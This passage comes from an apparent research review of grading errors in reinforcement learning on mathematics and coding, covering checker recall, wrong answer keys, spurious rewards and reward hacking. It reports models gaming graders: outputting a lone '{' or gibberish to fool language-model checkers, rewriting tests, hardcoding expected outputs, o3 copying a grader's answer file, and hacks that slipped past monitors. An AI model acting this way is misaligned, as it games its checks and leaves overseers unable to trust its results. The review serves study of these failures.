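Recall was also lower for stronger models. With the Hugging Face checker, it averaged 0.92 for two models that reason at length, well below its level for weaker models. The researchers attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and so harder to match. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so the same checkers may have lower recall on today's models' answers to hard problems.

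*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined answers that a popular rule-based checker had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and 226,000 of its responses contained a boxed answer but failed the checker. Two language models then judged each of these responses, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of those 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models on only one.

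This figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of all the model's responses as the abstract says. That share grows with the model's accuracy even if the checker stays the same. The checker in the illustration above rejects 479 answers, and 84 of them (17.5%) are right. If 900 of the 1,000 answers had been right, it would have rejected 126 right answers and about 92 wrong ones, and the share would have been 58%. Xu and colleagues collected about a million responses. If nearly all of them contained a box, the checker rejected roughly 10% of the right answers, which is close to the other measurements. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

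In the *TinyV* data, checkers most often rejected correct answers because the answer key or the model's answer contained ordinary language, which rules written for formulas handle poorly. The next most common cause was formatting, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in the key and an inequality in the model's answer. More than half of the rejected answers to Chinese school problems were correct.

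These errors also cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight attempts at the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. A checker with an average recall of 0.86 could therefore accept nearly every right answer to most problems but reject nearly every right answer to a few.

### Rewriting correct answers

These tests rely on language models to judge which answers are right. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids this by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any checker that rejects a rewritten answer is wrong. Xin also changed the meaning of some answers to test whether checkers would accept wrong ones. The study collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers across 43 kinds of change.

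The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent answers. A program that cleans up and compares text accepted the most, and the Hugging Face checker accepted the fewest when set to read only plain expressions. In its default setting, which reads LaTeX, it accepted 79.9%, and the two settings disagreed on half of the answers. About 2,000 of the reference answers were artificial, and without them the range was 57.5% to 88.3%.

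Spaces, line breaks and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the wrong rejections in the default setting and 74.1% in the plain one. Both settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop followed. Earlier documentation attributed the failures to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, but Xin points out that stray punctuation is much easier to fix.

Xin's test counts every kind of rewriting, however rarely models produce it, and models seldom put a full stop or a line break inside the box. The 53.8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the recall a developer would get in training. The rarity of some of these rewritings is probably also why the Hugging Face checker scored 93% on answers that models wrote and about 80% on Xin's. The audit does show that changing the settings can change which notation earns reward.

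It also found a clear false positive in one of the four checkers, which compares text first, then numbers, then symbols. When comparing numbers, this checker accepts any answer within one part in 10,000 of the key, so it accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. Its average error rate on off-by-one answers was 16%, which doesn't show this threshold. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

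The checker's tolerance grows with the size of the reference answer. If that answer is 1,048,576, the checker would accept any whole number within about 100 of it. Counting problems can have answers that large, so a good estimate would earn full reward. The fault would not affect grading on AIME problems, whose answers never exceed 999.

### Asking a model about the rejected answers

Developers can recover many false negatives by having a language model recheck each answer the original checker rejects. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the best combination of checker and model raised recall on Skywork-OR1 from 87.7% to 97.6% and lowered precision only from 98.8% to 98.0%.

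The researchers then gave the model checkers deliberately bad answers to 471 problems. Some were a single character such as "{", some were gibberish, and some contained text meant to persuade the checker that the answer was right. The model used in that best combination accepted 28.5% of one kind of bad answer and 22.1% of another. A small mathematics model accepted 44.4% of the answers that were only an empty symbol. xVerify-3B, a checker that gives a verdict without reasoning first, accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of bad answer.

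Adding a language model to a rule-based checker replaces many false negatives with a smaller number of false positives, some of which a model in training could learn to produce at will. The claim that mathematical checkers almost never accept a wrong answer holds only for rule-based checkers with sensible tolerances.

### Wrong answer keys

Every rate so far assumes that the answer key is correct. If the key mistakenly lists 28 as the sum of the divisors of 28, a test of the checker counts 28 as right and the correct answer, 56, as wrong.

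*KisMATH* (2025) found 11 wrong answers in the answer key and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 problems from the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. That is about 2% in all. The paper checked only the problems where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the key, so it would have missed any mistake that o3 shared.

Training sets probably have higher error rates, because developers often assemble them automatically from online sources. *RREDCoT* (2026) reports a manual inspection of a training set of about 7,000 problems drawn from other mathematics datasets, and gives the error rate as 15, presumably meaning per cent. Almost all the problems that looked easy but were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution had wrong answer keys. They seemed hard because models kept giving the right answer and being marked wrong.

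How developers build these datasets helps explain the errors. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) attributes many wrong questions and answers in NuminaMath, a large, widely used collection, to software that scans and parses web pages. NuminaMath has no separate list of answers, so *Big-Math* (2025) describes building one by searching each written solution for a boxed answer and dropping any solution that does not have exactly one. Errors can spread because datasets borrow from each other. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced 1.45 million training problems and attributed more than 99% of them to 20 original sources.

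A key can also be correct but incomplete. If a problem asks for a prime that divides 28, both 2 and 7 are right, but the key may list only 7. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a set of model answers to DeepScaleR problems that earlier researchers had marked as wrong. They removed 16.4% of the set because those answers were actually right, and found that 9.0% of the set had been rejected because of incomplete keys. Like the *TinyV* figure, these are shares of the rejected answers, not of all answers. Zhu and Kang regard checker errors as engineering problems that developers can often fix, and wrong answers in the data as the lasting difficulty. Xin's full stops fit their view of checker errors.

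Developers usually look for wrong answer keys by having a strong model solve the problems again. In *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model matched the key for about 80% of the problems on its first attempt and for another 8% within four more attempts. The other 12% were a mixture of wrong keys and problems that were too hard for the model. In building *DeepVision-103K* (2026), a dataset of mathematics problems with images, developers discarded 22,000 of 99,000 problems because the content was garbled or another model disagreed with the answer. The 12% and the 22,000 are better read as rough upper limits on wrong keys than as error rates, and they still miss wrong keys that the solving model happened to match.

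Those missed keys are the ones that matter most for reward-seeking. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) separates wrong keys that a model could produce as an answer from those it could not. If a scanning error turns 56 into 5,614, no attempt will match the key and the problem has no effect on training. But a key of 28 matches every attempt that makes the common mistake. A filter that has a model solve each problem again will remove the one with the scanning error but may well keep the one with the key of 28. *rStar2-Agent*, for example, keeps a problem if at least 2 of 16 attempts match the key. In the divisor example from the start of this reference, five of eight attempts ended in 28, so with a model like that one, the filter would almost certainly keep the problem. Such a filter reduces the number of wrong keys, but most of those that remain are ones a model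 can be rewarded for matching.

Checkers of formal proofs can also give wrong grades, because someone has to translate the theorem into formal language and the translation can be wrong. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 such translations in the ProofNet benchmark, which found that 104 were false and another 100 were not false but failed to express the intended theorem. A model gets no reward on a false statement, because no proof exists, but it can get full reward for proving a statement that differs from the intended theorem. ProofNet is a test set, and the error rate in training sets could be quite different.

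### What a model gains by knowing the grader

The argument from grader errors is usually about false positives, and a rule-based mathematics checker produces few. But a model can also gain by using the notation the checker accepts, as with 1/3 and 0.333. Suppose the answer key is π/4 and four of eight attempts reach the correct angle, two giving it as π/4 and two as 45°. If the checker accepts only π/4, the two π/4 attempts get an advantage of +1.73, and the two 45° attempts get −0.58, the same as the four wrong ones. The update trains the model both to solve the problem and to use radians.

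Models do seem to learn such things. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning. For a sample of 40 problems that the trained model got right more often than the untrained one, a reader compared an accepted answer from the trained model with a rejected answer from the untrained one. In 12 of the 40 cases, the two answers had the same value and differed only in form, units, a missing box or how the grader had marked them. Gupta and Joshi also mention models that learned to answer in Chinese when a checker rejected answers in English.

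In the illustration, a model that always used the accepted notation could earn up to 84 more rewards per 1,000 answers. If 5% of the keys were also wrong, a model that could predict them could earn up to 50 more. Both are far larger than the 5 wrong answers that the checker accepted, so counting only false positives would understate how much reward depends on the grader's peculiarities.

However, not all of these rewards favour a reward-seeking model. A preference for radians can become a habit, like the "python" trick, and a task-directed model learns it as easily as any other. Knowing the grader would help more when a training set combines sources with different conventions. If some keys give 1/3 and others 0.333, and the problem does not specify which, the model has to guess the format each time, because no single habit works for every key. Developers can avoid this by stating the format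 in the prompt, or by using only problems with whole-number answers, as *rStar2-Agent* does.

Wrong answer keys are harder to remove, and when the key is wrong, a correct answer gets no reward however it is written. A model that learns to match the grader benefits only where it can predict the error, and it probably couldn't predict a scanning error. No study cited here measures how many wrong keys follow a pattern that a model could learn.

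Nearly all of these rates come from answers that researchers sampled from a fixed model. Xu and colleagues also measured false negatives during training, on 5,000 problems chosen for difficulty, and found that on average about 20% of all attempts were right answers that the checker rejected. Rates from a fixed model are even less informative about false positives. The 5 wrong answers in the illustration do not show how many more a model could find by training against the checker. The checker with the loose tolerance would have shown perfect precision if none of the sampled answers had been a near miss on a large number.

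## What training does with a checker's errors

A checker's error rate can rise during training even though the checker stays the same, because training changes what the model writes. Suppose a checker accepts any answer that opens with a certain phrase, and the model opens 1% of its attempts that way. Tested before training, the checker would accept about 1% of wrong answers. But every wrong attempt with the phrase earns reward, so the updates make the phrase more common. If each update raised the odds of the phrase by 10%, the phrase would open half of all attempts after about 48 updates and 99% after about 96, at which point the checker would accept nearly every wrong answer.

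This can happen only if something in the output triggers the error. Egashira and colleagues call an error systematic if it depends on the problem or the output, and random if it depends only on whether the output is correct. A checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers at random will keep accepting 1% of them, whatever the model learns to write.

### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to training. Their answer depends on one number, which statisticians call Youden's index:

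$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that tosses a coin has J = 0.

Since every output earns either 1 or 0, J is also the difference in average reward between correct and wrong outputs. Group Relative Policy Optimization divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of a correct attempt is higher than that of a wrong one by J/σ. Rad and colleagues first simplify the model to a choice between a good solution and a bad one. The probability $p$ of the bad solution then changes at the rate

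$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

where η is the size of the update steps. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out. If J is 0, the model drifts, and if J is below 0, training makes the model worse until it always fails. Above 0, the size of J affects only the speed, so training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker.

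The rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones has J = 0.896 − 0 = 0.896, so training should take about 12% longer. Gupta and Joshi also report that a language model checking answers to the same 500 problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Its J is therefore 0.838 − 0.336 = 0.502. If both checkers' errors were random, training with either should eventually bring a model to the same accuracy.

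Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and flipping some of the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training. After 1,410 steps it solved 20.8% with no flips, 18.6% with J = 0.7, 13.4% with J = 0 and 0.16% with J = −0.1. With J = 0.3 it solved 16.0% if all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% if all were false positives. The model improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative, which fits the theory well. The runs were too short to show whether models trained with a noisy checker would eventually catch up with the one trained without flips.

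Results in mathematics are more mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached 72.0% on MATH-500, the same 500 problems, after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But flipping 30% made a Llama model of similar size collapse, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, which trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

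### Errors planted in decimal sums

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so that they could know the right verdict for every output. With an accurate checker, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. In the other runs, the researchers planted an error in the checker. They also tracked the oracle reward, the reward a perfectly correct checker would have given.

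After training, they tested the models on 500 new sums:

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, % correct | OLMo3-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers if the output contains `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
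| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected answers with `\[`, a common way to begin a formula in LaTeX, the models first stopped using it and then learned to add. The checker that rejected answers in English also only delayed learning, though for longer. Qwen switched to Chinese in response, while OLMo got past the checker by filling its responses with repeated English words that confused the language detector.

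Systematic false positives did more harm. A checker with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6 for the sum above. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and learning stalled because almost every attempt earned reward. Rewarding the word "Certainly" also led to a plateau. The models put it at the start of a mostly sound calculation and got the reward whether or not the result was right. When the rewarded word was "python", the models wrote code and made up its output, giving −33.054 for this sum.

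J does not predict the collapse. The last three checkers in the table accepted every right answer, so J was 1 minus the false positive rate and could not fall below 0. According to Rad and colleagues' theory, learning could then stall but not reverse, yet "python" reversed it. The theory assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong output. Here the wrong outputs that the checker accepted shared a feature that the models could learn to produce.

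The error rate at the start of training also doesn't reliably predict how well a model will perform afterward. In one test, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. On any given set of outputs, that checker makes no more errors than one that accepts near misses on both sides, and usually makes fewer. But the models trained with it ended up worse, OLMo especially. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

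### Which triggers take hold

To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

$S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage an accurate checker would give each output. In the divisor example, the two right attempts each got an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones each got −0.58. If a trigger phrase appears in both right attempts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is the average, (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3, or about +0.96. If it appears only in wrong attempts, its conditional advantage is −0.58. A developer can therefore use the measure to see whether the behaviour that accompanies the phrase tends to occur in right answers.

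The researchers then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. They give four of these runs as examples:

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
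| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that tended to appear with right answers led to plateaus, because the model kept doing the calculations while the checker stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat those instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but did no harm. It was rarer, and the model learned to give right answers without it.

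Egashira and colleagues say that a rare phrase associated with wrong answers fades because correct work does not reinforce it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the checker still rewarded the phrase whenever it appeared. The model seems to have two competing ways to earn reward, getting the sums right and writing the phrase, and the phrase fades if the model becomes good at the sums before it has written the phrase often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

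Other runs also suggest that the model has to come across the trigger often enough to learn to exploit it. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python", so it learned as if the checker were accurate. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit the error. The larger OLMo3-32B showed the same delays, plateaus and collapse as the two smaller models.

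Using the accurate checker at only every tenth step mostly reduced the plateaus to delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger but learned to include it in correct solutions, which satisfied both checkers.

Accepting near misses is a more realistic error than accepting an answer for containing "Certainly", which no real mathematics checker does. Xin found a checker in use that accepts answers within one part in 10,000. When Egashira and colleagues tried that tolerance on the instruction-tuned model, its accuracy reached a plateau. Looser tolerances made it collapse. However, sums with many decimal places make near misses unusually easy.

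### Real checkers in training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with several real checkers. In most runs, a language model rechecked the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. At intervals during training, GPT-4o graded Qwen's answers to 1,000 training problems to estimate the oracle reward.

One of the language-model checkers was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned for the job. Fine-tuning raised its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on a fixed set of answers that the rule-based checker had not accepted. It still did badly in training. From about step 450, the reward it gave rose sharply while the oracle reward fell steeply, because Qwen had learned to earn reward by answering with a single "{" or a long run of gibberish. On a second mathematics dataset, the two rewards diverged at about step 400. The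 best average score across six benchmarks in that run was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for a run that used only the rule-based checker.

Qwen did not exploit the same DeepSeek model without the fine-tuning, and the best score on the first dataset was 57.3, compared with 55.0 with rules alone. But that checker could still be fooled, since it accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols in the test with deliberately bad answers. The researchers suspect that Qwen was too weak to discover this weakness, in which case a stronger model might have exploited it.

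xVerify-3B, the checker that does not reason before its verdict, resisted best. Its reward never differed from the oracle reward by more than 0.004. The researchers plausibly suggest that a misleading answer has more opportunity to steer a checker that reasons first. But they trained with xVerify only once, and chance can matter a great deal. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that trained a model on the MATH dataset ten times, with a language model as judge and a different random seed each time. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly because the model began to submit empty answers that the judge accepted.

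With the rule-based checker alone, the training reward remained close to the oracle reward throughout. This is the best evidence here that an ordinary mathematics checker can stay accurate while a model trains against it, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model and a run of this length.

False negatives still lowered the score of the run with the rule-based checker, which stayed about 2 points behind the run with the unmodified DeepSeek checker even after more training. In *TinyV*, repairing false negatives raised the final average from 51.8 to 54.5. Egashira and colleagues found that false negatives mostly delayed learning, but their models could learn to avoid the planted errors. A real checker may reject every right answer to a particular problem, and then the model can learn nothing from that problem however long it trains.

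### Training on wrong answer keys

When the answer key is wrong, J is negative for that problem. In the divisor example, a checker with a key of 28 rejects both right attempts and accepts five of the six wrong ones, so J = 0 − 5/6, or about −0.83. The overall effect on the model depends on how many keys are wrong and how well what it learns from one problem carries over to others.

Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in answer keys with wrong ones written by a model, then trained models on those keys. Gupta and Joshi report that scores fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew. The average over five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with correct keys when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Egashira and colleagues report that the model trained with wrong keys still improved, though by less, whereas replacing the keys with random answers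 eliminated the benefit of training.

Surprisingly, a model can get better at mathematics even when its grader never rewards a right answer. One possible reason is that a model's wrong answers often come from a mostly sound method with a mistake. A model that leaves out 28 when summing the divisors of 28 has still done most of the work correctly, and the update reinforces the correct steps along with the mistake. An even more surprising result suggests that this explanation is incomplete.

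### Improvement under meaningless rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The model began at 49.4% on MATH-500. These were its gains after 300 steps:

| What earned reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
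| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly performed the same or worse after training on meaningless rewards, so something about the Qwen model must explain why it improved.

Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit, before this training, of writing Python code in its solutions, although it could not run the code. It wrote code in 65% of its solutions, and was right in 60.9% of those and only 28.0% of the others. Under random reward, the share of solutions with code rose to as much as 95.6%. The researchers also tried rewarding solutions only for containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99% of solutions contained code, and accuracy rose.

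Egashira and colleagues rewarded the same word, and their models collapsed. Conditional advantage explains the difference fairly well. If we treat all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions as a single group, the conditional advantage of writing code is about (0.609 − 0.494)/0.5, or +0.23. For the models that did decimal sums, writing code correlated with wrong answers.

It is harder to explain how random rewards can favour any habit. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model. If an update can raise any probability by at most a fifth, a word with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Over many random updates, this could favour whatever the model already tends to do. When they turned clipping off, they no longer saw a consistent improvement.

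Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small for the model to learn anything from it, and they report gains under random reward for Llama and QwQ models as well. They think stronger models benefit because they give fewer wrong answers, so random reward reinforces fewer of them. They also cite other researchers who found no consistent improvement.

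Qwen may also have already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models' training data, rewards based on something other than the correct answer changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

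Memorised problems cannot explain everything, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated problems. It compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when training on more selective data had begun. Both versions trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the attempts, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, while the earlier one never exceeded 9.5%. The later version's average gain was only 4.5 points, so most runs improved far less than the best one. Random rewards seem to change a model in arbitrary directions, which occasionally leads it to use an ability it already had.

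In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. After training on these prompts, a later version of OLMo-2 improved its score from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run.

A rise in accuracy therefore does not show what the model learned from the reward. The same caution applies to any other change during training, including a change in how a model reasons about its grader. Training a second copy of the model with random reward would help separate the reward's effects from what training would have brought out anyway. Using more than one family of models would also help, since Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

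### Triggers and the pursuit of reward

The models in these experiments learned triggers, but none of the results shows that they represented reward or wanted it. Answering "{" to every problem may be only a habit, like the "python" trick. Training made code more common even when a coin toss decided the reward, regardless of the output.

A reward-seeking model could have produced the same outputs. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by telling the trained model that the checker now accepts only right answers. A model that writes "{" out of habit would probably keep doing so, while a reward-seeking model that believed the researchers would go back to solving the problem. None of these studies included that test.

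## Reward hacking in mathematics compared with coding

Most published cases of reward hacking come from coding. Mathematics may give models less to exploit, or researchers may have looked for hacking mostly in code. The published rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they measure different things under different conditions.

### What a hacking rate counts

Suppose a coding model makes 100 attempts at a set of problems. It solves the problem properly in 20 attempts, gets a wrong program accepted by tampering with the tests in 5, tries to tamper and fails in 25, and fails without trying to tamper in the other 50. Its hacking rate is 5% if only successful hacks count, 30% if failed hacks count too, and 20% if the rate is the share of accepted programs that were hacks.

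Published studies also differ in how they count reward hacks. On standard coding problems, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counts hacks as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests, because a model that failed every test would otherwise seem never to hack. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts every run in which the logs show an exploit, even if the final answer is right. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) counts attempts to find a stored solution on a computer that holds none.

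The choice of problems and the prompt also affect how often models hack. Gui found that models seldom searched for stored solutions on easy problems, so an easy benchmark will make the same model look more honest than a hard one. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, an open model fine-tuned on examples of hacks exploited about 35% of new loopholes when prompted to look for them and fewer than 5% otherwise.

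Researchers also have to decide which outputs are hacks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out that they usually infer hacking from held-out tests, probes or anecdotes, because they don't know the true reward of each output. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones could be a hack or could just contain an ordinary bug.

### What the model can manipulate

When a program compares a final answer with a key, the model controls only the text it submits. If the key is right, a wrong answer earns reward only through a gap in the comparison, such as a loose numerical tolerance or a language-model checker that accepts a stray symbol as correct. These loopholes are few and narrow. Khalifa and colleagues go further, saying that in mathematics graded this way the reward and the real goal nearly coincide, "leaving no loophole to exploit". That is a little too strong,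 because Xin found a loose tolerance in a real checker, and it sets aside flawed positives, which are correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

A coding agent, which is a model that can run commands and edit files, has many more ways to reward hack than a model solving mathematics problems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that write the expected outputs into their programs or attack the tests themselves. In one of Thaman's tasks, the model had to search a large log for certain records, which takes about eight steps if done properly. OpenAI's o3 looked around the file system, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two steps.

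Test suites can also be wrong when nobody tampers with them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

Access to stored solutions can make a large difference to scores. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and its own coding models, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of repository tasks. The model scored 91.16% under a standard setup and 82.03% under a stricter one. Cursor found larger gaps for newer models than for older ones, except among OpenAI's GPT models. It says its own model's standard score reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes.

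Models exploit loopholes in mathematics when researchers plant them. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small and mid-sized models on mathematics problems with the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. In another version, the checker accepted any negative number. They added similar loopholes to coding problems by putting a solution in the prompt or by accepting any program that contained a certain common keyword.

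Wang and colleagues trained each model until it earned more reward than a copy trained without the loophole. The study therefore shows that models can learn to exploit loopholes in both mathematics and coding, but it does not show how readily they do so in each. The hacking was sometimes hard to see. With the checker that accepted negative numbers, for example, models worked through the problem as usual and put a minus sign in front of the result.

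The measured rate of reward hacking can also depend heavily on how well hacks are detected. Wang and colleagues had larger language models read the reasoning of a 3-billion-parameter model and flag hacks that used an answer in the prompt. They measured detection with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when detection is perfect. The monitors scored about 0.7 in mathematics but below 0.1 in coding, where the model wrote a plausible explanation for the solution it had copied. A researcher relying on these monitors could have found more hacking in mathematics than in coding even if the true rates were equal.

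### The same arithmetic with a test file

Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code, an environment that combines mathematics and coding. The model must write an arithmetic expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. The model receives the puzzle as two Python files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other contains the test.

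The model can edit both files. If it can't find an expression for 22, it can change the target to 15 and write 3 + 5 + 7, or it can rewrite the test to accept anything. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. The researchers separately check the expression against the original puzzle, so they know the true reward exactly. They count an output as a hack if it passes the test without solving that puzzle.

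They first trained eight open models directly on the puzzles. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although the same loophole was available throughout.

The results changed when the researchers fine-tuned models on worked examples first, as developers often do before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 examples and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept the 15,599 examples that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

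After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But once reinforcement learning began, several that had previously resisted started hacking within 100 steps. The hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked between 80% and 90% during training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 96.3% in a final test. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

To check that the hacks in the examples caused the model's hacking, Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles. They also varied the share of examples that were hacks for three small models, using 2,000 examples each time. When the share was 5%, Qwen2.5-3B ended with a hacking rate of about 19%. At 10% and 20%, its rate was roughly 45% to 52%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at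 every share, but it did so sooner when the share was higher.

The examples also affected which hack the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, nearly always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered hacking during reinforcement learning, always changed the target to something it could reach. This fits the condition that a model must try a hack before training can reinforce it, and a few examples are enough to make some models try.

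The models carried the behaviour over to other coding problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, a language model judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests had been written merely to match them. By its count, the hacking rate rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models now wrote the expected outputs into their programs instead of rewriting the test. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the grader. The judge's agreement with human annotators was only moderate to substantial, so these percentages are less certain than the puzzle results.

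Countdown-Code suggests that access to the grader matters more than the subject. In its setup, a wrong expression can earn reward only if the model edits a file. If the model could submit an expression but not edit files, its hacking rate would be zero by definition, even with the same arithmetic and fine-tuning, so the rate would not show whether the model was disposed to hack.

### Leaky tests that nobody attacks

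Zhang studied what happens when a coding grader makes natural mistakes and the model cannot tamper with it. The study used short Python exercises that come with about 3 tests each, and another project had generated about 105 extra tests for each exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 exercises, rewarding some copies with the original "leaky" tests and others with the extra "hardened" tests. Everything else was the same, including the 400 training steps and the five random seeds. Zhang also preregistered the main comparisons, fixing them in writing before seeing the data.

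The copies trained on leaky tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training than the other group, but scored only 0.20 points lower on exercises that neither group had trained on. The data were compatible with a gap of up to about 0.75 points, half of the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance for a harmless effect.

Of the programs that the leaky tests rewarded, 8.82% failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these failures and confirmed that 47.57% of the programs were wrong, with an uncertainty range of about 36% to 60%. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or for other reasons unrelated to correctness. So roughly 4% of the rewarded programs were wrong, compared with about 1% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accepted in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The models and problems were too different for the ratio to mean much, but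 one would expect the rate to be higher in coding.

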